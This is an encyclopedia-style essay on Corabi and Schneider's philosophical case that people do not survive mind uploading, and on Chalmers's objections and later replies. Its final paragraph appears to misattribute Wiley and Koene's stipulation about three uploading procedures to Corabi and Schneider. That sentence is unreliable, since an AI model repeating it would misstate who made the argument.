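# Corabi and Schneider's "If You Upload, Will You Survive?" (2014)

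## The question of surviving an upload, and the 2012 journal paper

"If You Upload, Will You Survive?" is a chapter by the philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider in Blackford and Broderick's *Intelligence Unbound* (2014), a collection of essays on machine intelligence and mind uploading. Corabi and Schneider conclude that if a procedure destroys someone's brain and recreates it in a computer, that person probably does not survive, and probably leaves behind no one close enough to count as a continuation. They reach the same conclusion whether the brain is destroyed all at once or piece by piece.

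### What uploading would involve

Uploading means recreating the organisation of a person's brain in a computer, with the aim that the person goes on living there. Nobody has yet done this to a human. In *Mind Uploading*, another chapter of the same book, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes a perfect upload, in which the computer would run one element for each neuron. Each element would give the same output as its neuron for any input, and the elements would be connected as the neurons were. Such a system is a functional duplicate of the brain, meaning that its parts are organised and interact as the brain's did, whatever the hardware.

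Corabi and Schneider discuss two forms of uploading, both of which destroy the brain. In instantaneous destructive uploading, a machine scans and destroys the whole brain at once, and a computer then builds a version of it from the scan. The word "instantaneous" is a slight idealisation, because the technique that many people expect to arrive first is slow. Technicians would freeze the brain, record its neurons and connections layer by layer, and load the record into a simulation. This still counts as instantaneous uploading because the brain never works as a hybrid, part tissue and part computer.

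Chalmers's example of gradual destructive uploading uses tiny robots. Each one attaches to a neuron, learns to imitate it, takes its place and transfers the processing to a computer by radio. This continues until no biological neurons are left, and the person might be awake the whole time.

In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber uses the now common labels "optimists" for those who think we can survive uploading and "pessimists" for those who think we cannot. Weber takes a position in between, arguing that a person might survive gradual replacement but not scanning and copying. Corabi and Schneider are pessimists about both.

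### Conscious, you, or a continuation of you

Whether an upload would be conscious is a separate question from whether the person would survive. Philosophers who hold a biological theory of consciousness think that no computer could be conscious. Functionalists think that the right organisation is enough, whatever the hardware, and Chalmers leans towards their view. His main reason is a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are gradually replaced with artificial ones. Consciousness could vanish when one particular neuron is replaced, fade while the person sincerely insists that nothing has changed, or remain throughout. He finds the last possibility by far the most plausible. If the biological theorists are right, there is nobody in the computer who could be the original person, so the arguments below grant that the upload is conscious.

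That still leaves open whether the upload would be *you*. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone kills Chalmers, he dies even if his twin lives on, because they are two people. They are exactly alike but not numerically identical, which would require them to be one and the same thing. In a later chapter for Clowes, Gärtner and Hipólito's *The Mind-Technology Problem* (2021), Schneider and Corabi say explicitly that by "survive" they mean numerical identity. On this definition, a digital copy that merely continues your memories and personality in a new host does not count as your survival.

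Corabi and Schneider then add a possibility between surviving and simply dying. Their example is an embryo called Ally, which splits into twins. Ally is not numerically identical to either twin, for reasons given below, but few people would say that Ally died. They call the twins continuations of Ally, meaning successors that are not the original but are close enough to it that the original did not simply end. A pessimist must therefore show both that the upload is not you and that it is not a continuation of you. Robert Clowes and Klaus Gärtner, in their own chapter of the 2021 book, complain that the notion is clear enough for embryos but much less clear for minds. They have a point, because memories and character do not divide the way cells do, and it is not obvious what the mental counterpart of Ally's split would be.

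### How the argument began

In 2010 Chalmers published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Most of the article concerns the singularity, a hypothetical runaway process in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines. It discusses uploading towards the end. Chalmers thought that people who wanted to match the speed and capacity of such machines would probably have to give up their biology, and he asked whether they could survive doing so.

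Chalmers gave one argument for each side. In the pessimist's argument, a nondestructive upload leaves the biological Dave, "BioDave", alive beside a digital one, "DigiDave". It is natural to say that BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is not, but then it is hard to see how destroying BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. In the optimist's argument, surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. No single operation seems to kill him, so the fully artificial Dave at the end should still be Dave. Chalmers said he could not be certain which side was right, but he was "reasonably confident" that people would survive gradual uploading, and he would be happy to do it himself if he faced the choice.

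The journal organized a symposium on the article, and the commentaries filled two issues. In his *Introduction* to the first (2012), Uziel Awret recalls agreeing on the plan with Chalmers at a party at the end of the 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), counts 26 commentaries and names three that deal mainly with personal identity, by Susan Blackmore, by Barry Dainton, and by Corabi and Schneider. The 2014 chapter grew out of the last of these, Schneider and Corabi's "The Metaphysics of Uploading" (2012, volume 19, issue 7–8, pages 26–44). Chalmers lists the pair among those who lean towards the idea of a singularity or at least discuss it sympathetically, but they disputed the hope that people could live through it as software.

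### The framework of the 2012 paper

Corabi and Schneider begin with the metaphysical notion of a substance, a particular thing that has properties and persists while some of them change. A tomato persists when it ripens from green to red, as does a person who forgets a language or loses a tooth. But a substance cannot survive the loss of certain other properties, and philosophers disagree about which ones a person can lose and still exist.

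There are two standard accounts of what a substance is. On the substrate view, a tomato's colour, shape and weight belong to an underlying bearer that is distinct from them. On the bundle view there is no such bearer, and the tomato is just its properties taken together. The substrate view seems bad for uploading, because copying someone's memories and temperament into a computer does nothing obvious to transfer their bearer. The bundle view seems more favourable, but it also requires more than a good match, since two tomatoes can match in every way a shopper could check and still be two tomatoes.

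Another choice is between two views of how people persist through time. Baber (2024), in *Personal Persistence and Post-Mortem Survival*, gives the usual definitions. On the three-dimensional view, a person is wholly present at every moment at which they exist, as a chair seems to be. On the four-dimensional view, people are long "worms" stretched through time, with a different part at each moment, just as an audience hears a different part of a concert at each moment. A three-dimensionalist will ask whether the thing wholly present in the computer on Tuesday was wholly present in the skull on Monday, while a four-dimensionalist will ask whether Monday's part and Tuesday's part belong to the same worm.

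The 2012 paper also considers four theories of the person, which Clowes and colleagues list:

- On a soul theory, a person is an immaterial soul, or has one essentially. A scan records neurons and connections, so the soul gets into the computer only if it somehow follows the data there.
- On a psychological continuity theory, memory, personality and other mental states link a person's earlier and later stages. A woman of 80 remembers being 40, and at 40 she remembered being 10, so she is the same person as the girl even if she has forgotten the girl's life entirely.
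- On a materialist theory, a person is a material thing, such as a brain or a living body. Someone with total amnesia is still the same person, because the same brain is still there.
- On the no-self view, the person is a kind of fiction, rather as the hunter Orion is a way of grouping some stars. Nobody survives an upload, but strictly speaking nobody survives the night either. Blackmore defended something close to this in the symposium and described it as liberating.

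Clowes and Gärtner think that the psychological theory offers uploading its best chance, which seems right, since an upload would keep memory and personality. They also report that Corabi and Schneider find uploading unpromising on every version of the substance account. That breadth is useful to the pessimist, because an argument that worked only for people who already identify themselves with their brains would have had a small audience. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers that Chalmers cites, 34% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of personal identity and only 17% towards a biological one.

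The substrate, bundle and dimension premises matter less than their place at the front of the paper might suggest. Chalmers remarks that, as Corabi and Schneider themselves note, their central arguments do not depend on these premises, and he sets them aside in his reply. The best known of the arguments, that an upload would have to jump from one place to another without crossing the space between, requires only that people persist roughly as other objects do.

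The framework's claim that a person is a particular thing is harder to drop. Schneider and Corabi put this claim first when they return to the subject in the 2021 volume. A computer program is a type, so the same program can run on a thousand machines at once. If people were types, two uploads of one woman would both be instances of her, and there would be no puzzle about which was the real one. Corabi and Schneider deny that people are types, and their argument from duplication relies on this.

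### The argument from duplication

Corabi and Schneider argue against Chalmers's best case for optimism about surviving an upload. Chalmers reasons that replacing one neuron does not interrupt a person's consciousness, and neither does replacing the next, so a single stream of consciousness runs through the whole of a gradual upload. He argues that the original person survives if there is a single stream.

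Corabi and Schneider answer with a case in which one person is gradually uploaded to two locations. Premise (A) below paraphrases their opening premise, which Chalmers quotes. The other steps are a reconstruction of how the argument most naturally continues.

(A) If gradual uploading preserves the continuity of a person's consciousness, then that continuity can be duplicated in several places.

(B) If someone duplicates it in two places, the result is two people, each as continuous with the original as the other.

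(C) Two people cannot both be numerically identical to one earlier person.

(D) So if gradual uploading preserves continuity of consciousness, a later person can have that continuity with an earlier person without *being* that person.

(E) So preserving continuity of consciousness is not enough to show that the original survives.

Premise (C) follows from the logic of identity. Suppose the original person is named Dana, and one upload of her runs in Lisbon and another in Oslo.

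1. Suppose that both are Dana: Lisbon = Dana, and Oslo = Dana.
2. Identity works in both directions, so if Oslo = Dana, then Dana = Oslo.
3. Identity also carries across a chain: if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*. Since Lisbon = Dana and Dana = Oslo, it follows that Lisbon = Oslo.
4. If Lisbon and Oslo are one and the same person, whatever is true of one is true of the other. But the Lisbon upload might be watching the rain while the Oslo upload is not, and an operator could switch one off and leave the other running.
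5. So they are not the same person, and the supposition in step 1 is false. At most one of them is Dana.

Chalmers uses the rule in step 3 to argue that Dave remains the same person through a hundred monthly operations, so optimists can hardly reject it here while relying on it in Dave's case.

Exactly one of the two could be Dana, but by premise (B) each has as good a claim as the other, so picking Lisbon would be arbitrary. Most people who follow the argument this far conclude that neither is Dana.

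The harder step is from this odd case to the ordinary one, with a single upload and no rival. Some philosophers hold a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. On that theory, Dana survives in Lisbon provided that nobody has made an equally good version in Oslo. The position is consistent but uncomfortable, because whether Dana is alive in Lisbon would then depend on what a technician did in another country, even if nothing in Lisbon differed. Chalmers notes that some people will find survival "unacceptably extrinsic" on such a view. Anyone who accepts this consequence can accept everything in the Lisbon and Oslo story and still expect to survive an upload that produces only one successor.

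Four-dimensionalists can also reply that two worms could share everything up to the upload, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. In that case there were two people in Dana's body all along, and each of them lives on in one of the machines. This is strange to believe about someone who has not uploaded yet, but it breaks no rule of identity. So if the duplication argument is one of the central arguments, the claim that they do not depend on the dimension premises seems a little too strong.

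Chalmers doubts premise (A) because he pictures gradual uploading differently from Corabi and Schneider. The argument also may not be specific to uploading. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, had already argued that uploading raises problems of identity no more and no less difficult than those raised by the bodily transfers philosophers have long discussed. Duplication supports his view because a teleporter that could build one copy of a traveller could build two, and the same five steps would apply even though no computer is involved.

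Even if the argument from duplication succeeds, it concerns only identity and does not rule out continuation. Ally also has two successors, neither of which is Ally, and Corabi and Schneider do not think that Ally died. An optimist could therefore concede the argument and say that Dana continues as Ally did. To block that reply, Corabi and Schneider need a relevant difference between an embryo that divides and a brain that a machine reads, destroys and rebuilds elsewhere.

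## The chapter's case against survival, and how it differs from the journal paper

Corabi and Schneider first argue that the upload cannot be the original person, because the person would have had to jump through space to reach the computer. They then use physical continuity to distinguish uploading from an embryo's division into twins. The embryo passes its own cells on to the twins, while the computer receives only a description of a brain.

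The chapter has fifteen pages and five sections. The introduction and "Uploading and personal identity" set up the problem, and by page 132 Corabi and Schneider are asking whether the upload is the "very same person" as the one who entered the scanner. In "Putting metaphysics to work" they apply the notion of a substance, which they take from the 2012 paper, to such a case. The last two sections are "Response to Chalmers" and a conclusion.

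### The discontinuity argument

Their main argument has four steps, reconstructed here:

1. A person is a substance, and persists under the same conditions as other ordinary objects.
2. Ordinary objects do not stop existing in one place and start again in another without passing through the places and times between.
3. To survive an instantaneous destructive upload, a person would have to do exactly that.
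4. So nobody survives an instantaneous destructive upload, and whoever is in the computer is someone else.

Schneider and Corabi's 2021 chapter gives the clearest illustration. A machine scans and destroys Fernando's brain in Siena, and a computer in Washington, D.C. rebuilds its organisation. Anyone who thinks Fernando survives has to say that he stopped existing in Siena at the moment of the scan and resumed his life in Washington almost instantly, without ever crossing the Atlantic.

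Information about Fernando's neural connections crossed the Atlantic, but Schneider and Corabi deny that this information was Fernando. If an architect in Siena emailed the complete plans of a house to a builder in Washington, who then built an exact match, nobody would think that the house had moved. Likewise, if Fernando's file sat on a disk for a year, Fernando would not have spent the year there. Even on the most generous reading, he exists again only when the computer has used the file to make a copy. The fact that his brain caused the copy to be the way it is does not show that he moved, since the first house also caused the second to be the way it is.

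The distance between the two cities makes no difference. Even if the computer were on the next bench, Fernando would still be at the scanner and then at the computer, without any part of him crossing the space between them.

Speed matters less than Corabi and Schneider first suggested. In 2012 they complained that the motion was "unprecedentedly rapid" and "oddly discontinuous". They still list speed as a problem in 2021, but they say that the mere speed of Fernando's transition is not what causes the trouble. The later emphasis is better, because the gap would remain even if a courier carried the data to Washington on a drive and the freeze-and-slice technique took months.

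### How strong is the rule against jumping?

Corabi and Schneider do not prove that ordinary objects never jump, but they call such jumps "incompatible with standard views about the endurance conditions of ordinary objects" (p. 136, quoted in Clowes and Gärtner). They add that the intuitions behind these views are much stronger than any intuition about whether a particular person goes on existing. So they think you should trust even a strong feeling that you would wake up in the computer less than your conviction that chairs do not vanish from the kitchen and reappear in the garden.

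This ranking of the two seems reasonable. If a company scanned a customer's chair, burned it and printed another from the scan, she would probably doubt that the new chair was her old one.

Weber offers a deeper reason for the rule. An object that persists causes its own later states from within, which metaphysicians call immanent causation. For example, a ball is red and round now because that same ball was red and round a moment ago. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled away over the centuries and someone arranged all the original matter exactly as before, Weber thinks the result would be a replica. An upload has a weaker claim to be the original than the rebuilt statue does, since it contains none of the original matter.

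There are apparent exceptions. If a watchmaker takes a watch apart, leaves the pieces in a drawer and later puts them back together, most people would say the customer gets the same watch back. But the pieces of the watch existed continuously throughout, whereas no part of Fernando's computer came from his skull.

The word "endurance" raises a smaller difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Parts* gives endurance and perdurance as the two standard views of persistence, which are the three-dimensional and four-dimensional views under other names. Read strictly, the sentence on page 136 would apply only to three-dimensionalists. Corabi and Schneider probably meant it more broadly, because in 2021 they also ask that a person's history be "wormlike". Still, four-dimensionalists have less reason to forbid gaps. They might allow that a person can persist through a gap, just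 as a concert with an interval is still one concert.

Believers in an immaterial soul may object that a soul has no location and so cannot jump from one place to another. Schneider and Corabi accept that the argument needs qualifying for this view, but think a version of it still applies.

### What a believer in psychological continuity would reject

A psychological continuity theorist would reject the claim, in step 1, that people persist under the same conditions as chairs and statues, but can grant that Fernando is a particular thing, that chairs do not jump, and that Fernando would have to jump. On this theory, the man in Washington is Fernando because he has Fernando's memories and character, and he needs no path between the two cities.

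Schneider and Corabi answered this in 2021. They doubt that an upload would preserve psychological continuity in the full sense. To remember his child's birthday party, a father may need more than a state that reproduces what the party was like. The party may also have to cause that state in a suitably intimate way, and a route through a scanner, a file and a computer may be too indirect.

This seems a demanding standard for memory. Clowes and Gärtner point out that every act of recall changes the underlying trace. By the time anyone scans the father's brain, his trace of the party may have changed several times, but we do not usually say that he has stopped remembering it. Schneider and Corabi's other answer is stronger, but it reuses the duplication argument, this time against psychological continuity, and has the same weaknesses.

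Walker concedes more to the pessimist. Walker agrees that uploading does not preserve token identity, meaning that the upload is not the same particular person, but holds that it does preserve type identity and that a person may have good reason to think this makes up for the loss. Corabi and Schneider could accept the point about token identity without changing their argument, which leaves Walker disagreeing with them about whether their conclusion should bother anyone.

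### Why the upload is not a continuation

The discontinuity argument doesn't rule out the idea that Fernando continues in Washington in the way that Ally the embryo continues in her twins. Corabi and Schneider rule this out on page 137 by asking what makes Ally and brain transplants clear cases of continuation.

The twins' bodies grow from Ally's in the ordinary way, with no point at which her matter disappears and is replaced by a description. In the best-known transplant story, surgeons move each half of a brain into a different body. Neither patient can be identical to the donor, for the same reason that neither twin can be identical to Ally, but each has a large piece of the donor's living brain. Corabi and Schneider conclude that our judgements about continuation depend strongly on physical continuity between the bodies or, in the transplant case, between the brains. Uploading provides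 neither kind of continuity and, unlike the two clear cases, also involves a switch from a biological body to a machine.

Gualtiero Piccinini, another contributor to the 2021 volume, draws a similar line. Piccinini thinks that half of a split brain at most continues half of the original mind. Even so, splitting a brain preserves at least half of the original, whereas simulating or replacing one does not. (He also notes that the double transplant is physiologically impossible, because half a brain cannot control a whole body.)

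Not everybody shares the intuition about Ally. About 1 in 200 early embryos split this way, usually within a couple of days of conception, according to a post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog. The post's answer to whether the embryo survives is "Maybe. Yes, and also no", with the suggestion that two slightly later embryos may have replaced the first. The post also treats uploading as relevantly similar to twinning, a comparison that Corabi and Schneider reject.

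A more serious problem is that the two cases do not show *why* physical continuity matters. A two-day-old embryo has no memories or character, so its body is the only thing that could continue. A transplanted half-brain does carry memories and character, and perhaps that is why we care where it goes. An optimist can therefore accept both of Corabi and Schneider's verdicts and still say that, for creatures with minds, the mind is what has to continue. To rule this out, they would need a case in which the psychology continues without the tissue and people agree that there is no continuation. Uploading is the obvious candidate, but they cannot use it without assuming what they set out to show.

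### Gradual uploading and the "dramatic moment"

Corabi and Schneider think that gradual uploading raises exactly the same issues, although it seems to avoid them because the whole person never has to move at once. Each time the machine destroys a part of the brain, the computer has to process the information about that part before anything can take over its work. They call this a "dramatic moment" (p. 138).

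Suppose that the machine uploads Fernando in a hundred instalments. After the first, 1% of the system that supports his mind is in Washington and 99% is in Siena. Like the whole brain in the original story, that 1% ceased to exist in Siena, and a computer built something with the same function in Washington. The same thing happens ninety-nine more times. By the end, the hundred small jumps have covered the same gap as one large jump, and no part of Fernando has travelled.

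This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that slowness alone solves the problem, but it is much weaker against a version in which the new parts go where the old ones were. If a surgeon replaces each dying neuron with an artificial one in the same place, the finished brain is still in Fernando's skull, and nothing has jumped from Siena to another location.

Corabi and Schneider chose ordinary objects as the standard, and these then seem to support the optimist's view. Weber calls it a platitude that such objects can survive having parts replaced. A tree loses its leaves and grows new ones, and a car is still the same car after a garage replaces its worn parts. But if the garage replaced every part overnight, the owner would have a new car.

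The optimists Wiley and Koene, whose argument Weber reconstructs, deny that the rate of replacement could matter. They estimate that replacing a whole brain at 1,000 neurons per second would take around 1,000 days. One could speed this up in tiny steps until it took an instant, and they argue that any cutoff speed for survival would be arbitrary. Weber replies that the rate is only a sign of how much immanent causation there is. On the slow schedule, about a thousandth of the brain changes each day, so the remaining parts largely determine what the brain does next. Instant replacement leaves no old parts to do this.

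Wiley and Koene make a parallel point about space. Even an artificial neuron fitted inside the skull will be a few microns from where the old one was, so either every displacement kills or none does. Corabi and Schneider agree that the size of the gap is irrelevant, which might seem to commit them to saying that a few microns are fatal. They can avoid this by distinguishing the part from the whole. The old neuron does not survive its replacement, but the brain around it stays in place, just as a ship stays in place when a carpenter fits a new plank slightly out of line. However, the brain's staying in place is also a reason to think that it survives, which counts against their pessimism.

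So the case against gradual uploading depends a good deal on where the replacement parts are, and it is weaker than the case against instantaneous uploading. Corabi and Schneider may be marking a slight difference when they find "considerable reason" for pessimism about instantaneous uploading and "good reason" for pessimism about gradual uploading.

Clowes and Gärtner try to remove the sudden jump from brain to computer. They imagine someone who relies so heavily on a phone and its apps for memory and planning that these count as part of the person's mind. Those parts have always been digital, so nobody needs to scan them, and the digital share of the mind could grow over decades. Schneider and Corabi answer that the links between a phone and a brain are far too limited. A heart-rate app takes input from one sensor and shows its output on one screen, which is closer to how glucose detectors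 in the pancreas work than to the connections within a brain. The brain would still be doing nearly all the important work when it was uploaded, so the jump would be as big as ever. Their answer seems right for present-day phones.

### The 2012 and 2014 versions compared

The 2014 chapter has a new title and deals with Chalmers in the fourth of its five sections, before a conclusion that takes the reply into account. This does not quite match Schneider's description in her own list of publications, where she calls it a reprint of the 2012 paper "with postscript", which suggests a light revision.

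| | 2012 paper | 2014 chapter | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership | Readers of a journal symposium | Readers of a mixed essay collection | Venues documented; a broader intended audience inferred |
| Metaphysics | Substances, persistence through time, four theories of the person | Substances kept, the rest probably shortened | Keeping documented; shortening inferred |
| Examples | Notion of continuation already present | Ally and brain transplants | Presence in 2014 documented; carried over from 2012 by inference |
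| Reply to Chalmers | None | A section of its own | Documented |
| Duplication argument | Present | Probably present | Inferred |

The audience probably changed less than the change of venue suggests. Blackford and Broderick's contributors include a science fiction novelist, a software consultant to the game industry and a paediatric cardiologist who writes about *Star Trek*, so the book was clearly not for metaphysicians alone. The symposium wasn't either, since Awret lists Ray Kurzweil among its contributors, along with Broderick, Ben Goertzel and Robin Hanson, all three of whom also wrote for the book. Schneider marks her non-technical pieces with an asterisk, and the entry that covers both versions has none.

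The chapter probably leaves out the journal paper's finer metaphysics. It is fifteen pages long and the paper is nineteen, even though the chapter also includes a reply to Chalmers. This is weak evidence, since a page of the book may hold more words than a page of the journal. Schneider and Corabi's footnotes in the 2021 volume also support this guess. There they cite the 2012 paper for the version of the argument aimed at believers in souls and for variations on Fernando's case, and the 2014 chapter for their reply to Chalmers. They cite both for personal identity in general.

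The same footnotes credit the term "continuation" to the 2012 paper and explain it with the example of an embryo that splits into twins. The Ally example was therefore probably not a new idea in 2014, although the name "Ally" may have been new.

The reply to Chalmers is the only certain addition, because he published his objections in response to the 2012 paper. It is also the best reason to think that the duplication argument stayed in, since Chalmers had disputed that argument and it would have been odd to answer him in a reprint that dropped it. But no section heading mentions duplication, and Clowes and Gärtner focus their account of the chapter on discontinuity, so the duplication argument may have had a smaller part than before.

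## Chalmers's objections and the chapter's reply

Chalmers objected to the argument against jumping, the account of gradual uploading and the duplication argument. Corabi and Schneider answer him in the 2014 chapter, but only their answer to the first objection is well documented, because they summarise it in a footnote to their 2021 chapter.

### Yale and the databases

Chalmers offers Yale University as a counterexample to the rule that objects do not jump. He says Yale moved from Wethersfield to New Haven in 1713, perhaps at the moment somebody issued a decree, without passing through the places between, though he admits that he does not know the exact circumstances. (The college was in fact still at Saybrook in 1713 and moved to New Haven a few years later, but Chalmers needs only a university that *could* move like this.) He adds that a university might exist in both towns for a while,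 or for a time be nowhere.

Schneider and Corabi reply that a university is a conventional object, while a human being is a natural one. They accept that Yale did not travel continuously along the road, even if some of its constituents did. But whether a university still exists, and where, depends heavily on social facts. If the trustees, the teachers and the government all agree that the college is now in New Haven, there is nothing further to find out. Agreeing that a woman is in Washington, however, does not move her there.

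This seems a good answer to the Yale example, and Chalmers comes close to conceding it in his own chapter of the 2014 book. He discusses the ship of Theseus, whose crew gradually replaces its planks. He says it is natural to treat whether it is still the same ship as a partly verbal question, but that the question of personal survival "runs deeper than that". If this difference makes ships a doubtful guide to whether people survive, universities must be even less reliable.

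This answer makes it harder to use chairs and watches as evidence, though. In 2014 Corabi and Schneider appealed to how "ordinary objects" persist, but by 2021 they were talking about any "normal natural macroscopic object". Chairs and watches are ordinary, but hardly natural in the intended sense of marking a division in the world that would exist whatever people thought. If chairs are conventional, they cannot support a rule about people, but if they are natural enough to count, it is harder to see why Yale is not. Corabi and Schneider would do better to rely on rocks, trees and cats, which also move continuously. Even then, an optimist could say that cats have only ever moved continuously because nobody has been able to scan one and rebuild it.

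Chalmers considers whether people might differ from universities by being fundamental, meaning that they aren't made of anything smaller. He rightly points out that this would not help Corabi and Schneider, who want their argument to work for materialists, who think that people consist of cells and molecules. But a natural object need not be fundamental. A star consists of smaller things, and it exists regardless of what anyone decides about it. So a materialist who thinks that a person is a brain or a living body can accept the reply.

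The chapter's reply is less secure for anyone who doubts that there are deep facts about personal survival. Chalmers has some sympathy with that view. On the version he finds most consistent, many relations link a person to later people, and none of them gives us a special reason to care. If we came to care about our uploads as we now care about our future biological selves, he says, uploading would be on a par with ordinary survival. A person's persistence would then be rather like that of an institution such as Yale. The chapter denies this view by calling people natural objects, but does not refute it.

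Chalmers's other example is an electronic database, which an administrator can copy to a new server and delete from the old one. The 2021 footnote discusses only Yale, and convention seems a weaker answer for a database. A company may decide which copy counts as its official database, but the data would be on the new server even if everyone forgot about them.

Goldwater (2021) gives a better answer in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*. A fax machine sends instructions for marking another sheet of paper, and the original stays where it was. For the same reason, scanning a manuscript can preserve the novel even if someone then burns the manuscript, but scanning a painting preserves only an image of it. Goldwater explains the difference by treating a novel as an abstract object, which can have many equally good copies, and a painting as a concrete particular. A database is like a novel in that "moving"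 it means making another copy, which doesn't explain how a particular thing could move.

Corabi and Schneider can use this answer because they already hold that people are particulars, not types. It also lets them reach their conclusion about scanning without the rule against jumping. An optimist could still insist that people are more like novels than paintings. Goldwater leaves that possibility open, and argues against Parfit that we can love abstract things, as people love a symphony and not just one performance of it. But if people were like novels, every copy of Dana would have an equal claim to be her.

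### Replacing one neuron at a time

Chalmers objects that Corabi and Schneider have the wrong process in mind when they discuss gradual uploading. In 2012 they wrote of a "dramatic moment" when the computer assembles the data and "the isomorph is born" (an isomorph is a functional duplicate). Chalmers says that no such moment occurs in gradual uploading as he conceives of it.

Chalmers's sequence starts with a brain that is 100% biological. Devices then take over the work of 1% of it, neuron by neuron, exchanging signals with the other 99% just as the old neurons did. The next system is 98% biological and 2% silicon, and so on until no tissue is left. Every stage is a complete, working system organised as the original brain was, so a functional duplicate never starts up from nothing, and the last replacement is no bigger than the first. If the devices are in a distant computer, the person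 also changes location gradually, one neuron at a time.

It is not clear how the chapter answers this. Schneider and Corabi do not summarise an answer in 2021, and Clowes and Gärtner do not report one when they discuss gradual uploading. The one clue is that the 2012 wording describes a single moment when the whole duplicate comes into existence, whereas Clowes and Gärtner's paraphrase of the chapter describes such a moment for each replaced part. If the paraphrase is accurate, Corabi and Schneider may have exchanged one large jump for many small ones, which would be a sensible response to Chalmers.

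But they would then have to explain why a jump by one tiny part matters to the whole person. Chalmers notes that if replacing a single neuron could kill someone, the everyday death of neurons might be killing us without our noticing. One could say instead that the person dies gradually, but Chalmers sees no good reason to describe the process that way, and the same worry would arise about the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain.

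Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, argues against this comparison with ordinary turnover. "Mortal computation" depends on one particular piece of hardware and ends when that hardware fails, and Wang thinks consciousness does too. A living brain maintains and repairs itself as its matter changes, but installing silicon neurons replaces the processes that do this. A silicon neuron might copy a cell's signals for a time without copying its chemistry or its interactions with nearby blood vessels and support cells. After enough replacements, Wang argues, any consciousness that remains belongs to a new system.

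Wang's objection gives pessimists a reason to treat silicon differently from natural turnover, which the talk of dramatic moments does not. However, it relies on rejecting Chalmers's assumption that each device does everything the old neuron did. Wang allows that such a replacement is metaphysically possible, but doubts that the laws of nature permit it. Wang also doesn't say how many replacements would be too many. Much of the objection would disappear if engineers could build neurons that repaired themselves and worked properly with the surrounding tissue.

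Goldwater thinks the two sides use "uploading" to mean different things. Corabi and Schneider mean sending data from a source to a separate receiver, so it is natural to expect a moment when the new system starts up. Chalmers means replacing the parts of one thing. Goldwater compares this with "gradual faxing," in which someone replaces a sheet of paper bit by bit and nobody at the other end of the line receives a fax.

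That explains much of the disagreement, but Chalmers's procedure does not always fit Goldwater's description. His tiny robots may transfer a neuron's work to a computer by radio, so parts get replaced and information also leaves the skull. The question is then whether a distant device can be part of the same brain or mind. Schneider and Corabi are surprisingly open to this. They find it plausible that an artificial brain part could work wirelessly from outside the body, and they accept that a remote device might one day be as richly connected to the brain as the brain's own parts are. They insist, fairly, that this would not show that the same individual survives. But distance alone gives them little reason to object to the 99% stage, where the other 1% is in Washington.

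Chalmers has the stronger argument in this exchange. He shows that the sequence contains nothing like the start-up of a new machine, though he does not prove that the person survives all of it.

### One person, two uploads

Chalmers also doubts that a gradual upload to two places would be as easy as the duplication argument suggests. Suppose that the two computers in Dana's case, one in Lisbon and one in Oslo, both start by simulating the same neuron.

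If the Oslo computer only receives signals, it is a backup and plays no part in Dana's thinking. If both computers send the same signal back, either would be enough on its own. Chalmers says it is most natural to count the brain and both computers as a single system, which in effect has a spare part. There would be two people only if someone later separated the computers so that each ran on its own.

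Chalmers allows that this could happen, and that both resulting systems would then have "a sort of continuity of consciousness with the original". This concedes most of what the duplication argument needs. He can respond with a point from his reply to Barry Dainton, that continuity of consciousness can be our best guide to identity without being infallible. This is reasonable but weaker than his original argument, in which a single stream of consciousness was enough for the original person to survive.

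Chalmers compares the double upload to a surgeon gradually splitting an awake patient's brain. Philosophers call such cases fission. He says that perhaps the most natural view is that fission gives a kind of survival that falls short of numerical identity but still provides much of what we care about in it. He concludes that uploading adds no difficulties beyond those fission already raises.

This sounds a lot like continuation. Both sides accept that there is something between being the same person and simply dying, which Schneider and Corabi allow for in 2021 with the phrase "or something close", but they disagree about what qualifies. Corabi and Schneider look for physical continuity, as with Ally's twins. Chalmers draws on Derek Parfit, who argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is a psychological relation that one person can have to two successors. Even if a scanner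 had destroyed Dana's brain in an instant, both of her uploads could qualify on Parfit's view, but neither would on Corabi and Schneider's.

Gradual uploading is harder for Corabi and Schneider to rule out. The computers took over while Dana's living brain was still working, and the old and new parts ran together for much of the process. This is less physical continuity than an embryo has with the twins it splits into, but much more than a scan provides.

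Chalmers is also asking a different question. Continuation concerns whether the original died, and he is asking what is worth caring about. An upload might preserve a woman's memories and plans without any physical continuity. Even if Corabi and Schneider are right that this is not continuation, she may still have a reason to want it.

The fission reply has an awkward consequence for optimists as well. If Dave's body is still alive after the upload, and the relation that matters links Dave equally to BioDave and DigiDave, it is hard to say why only BioDave should keep Dave's possessions and friends. Chalmers calls such questions "uncomfortable", but he still thinks the fission reply is the optimist's best answer to the argument from nondestructive uploading.

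### Do gradual and instantaneous uploading stand or fall together?

Corabi and Schneider think that both kinds of uploading fail for the same reasons. Chalmers is inclined to think that both succeed, because he sees no obvious point at which speeding up Dave's operations would start to kill him. But he also offers what he considers the pessimist's best answer, that the intermediate systems may be essential to the person's survival.

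Dainton had already distinguished gradual uploading from instantaneous destructive uploading in the 2012 symposium. As Chalmers reports, Dainton holds that a person survives gradual uploading because a stream of consciousness, or at least the potential for one, continues throughout, while instantaneous destructive uploading breaks that continuity.

Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that this separation is a mistake. They compare three procedures:

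- In slow replacement, artificial neurons take over from the biological ones a few at a time.
- In instant replacement, an artificial neuron learns the behaviour of each biological one, and then a master switch replaces them all together.
- In scan-and-copy, technicians build an artificial brain from a scan of the original.

Corabi and Schneider stipulate that scan-and-copy, instant replacement and slow replacement all produce exactly the same artificial brain, down to the last atom. Scan-and-copy then differs from instant replacement mainly in how far the new neurons are from the old ones, and instant replacement differs from slow replacement in speed. If neither distance nor speed matters to survival, either all three preserve the person or none does.

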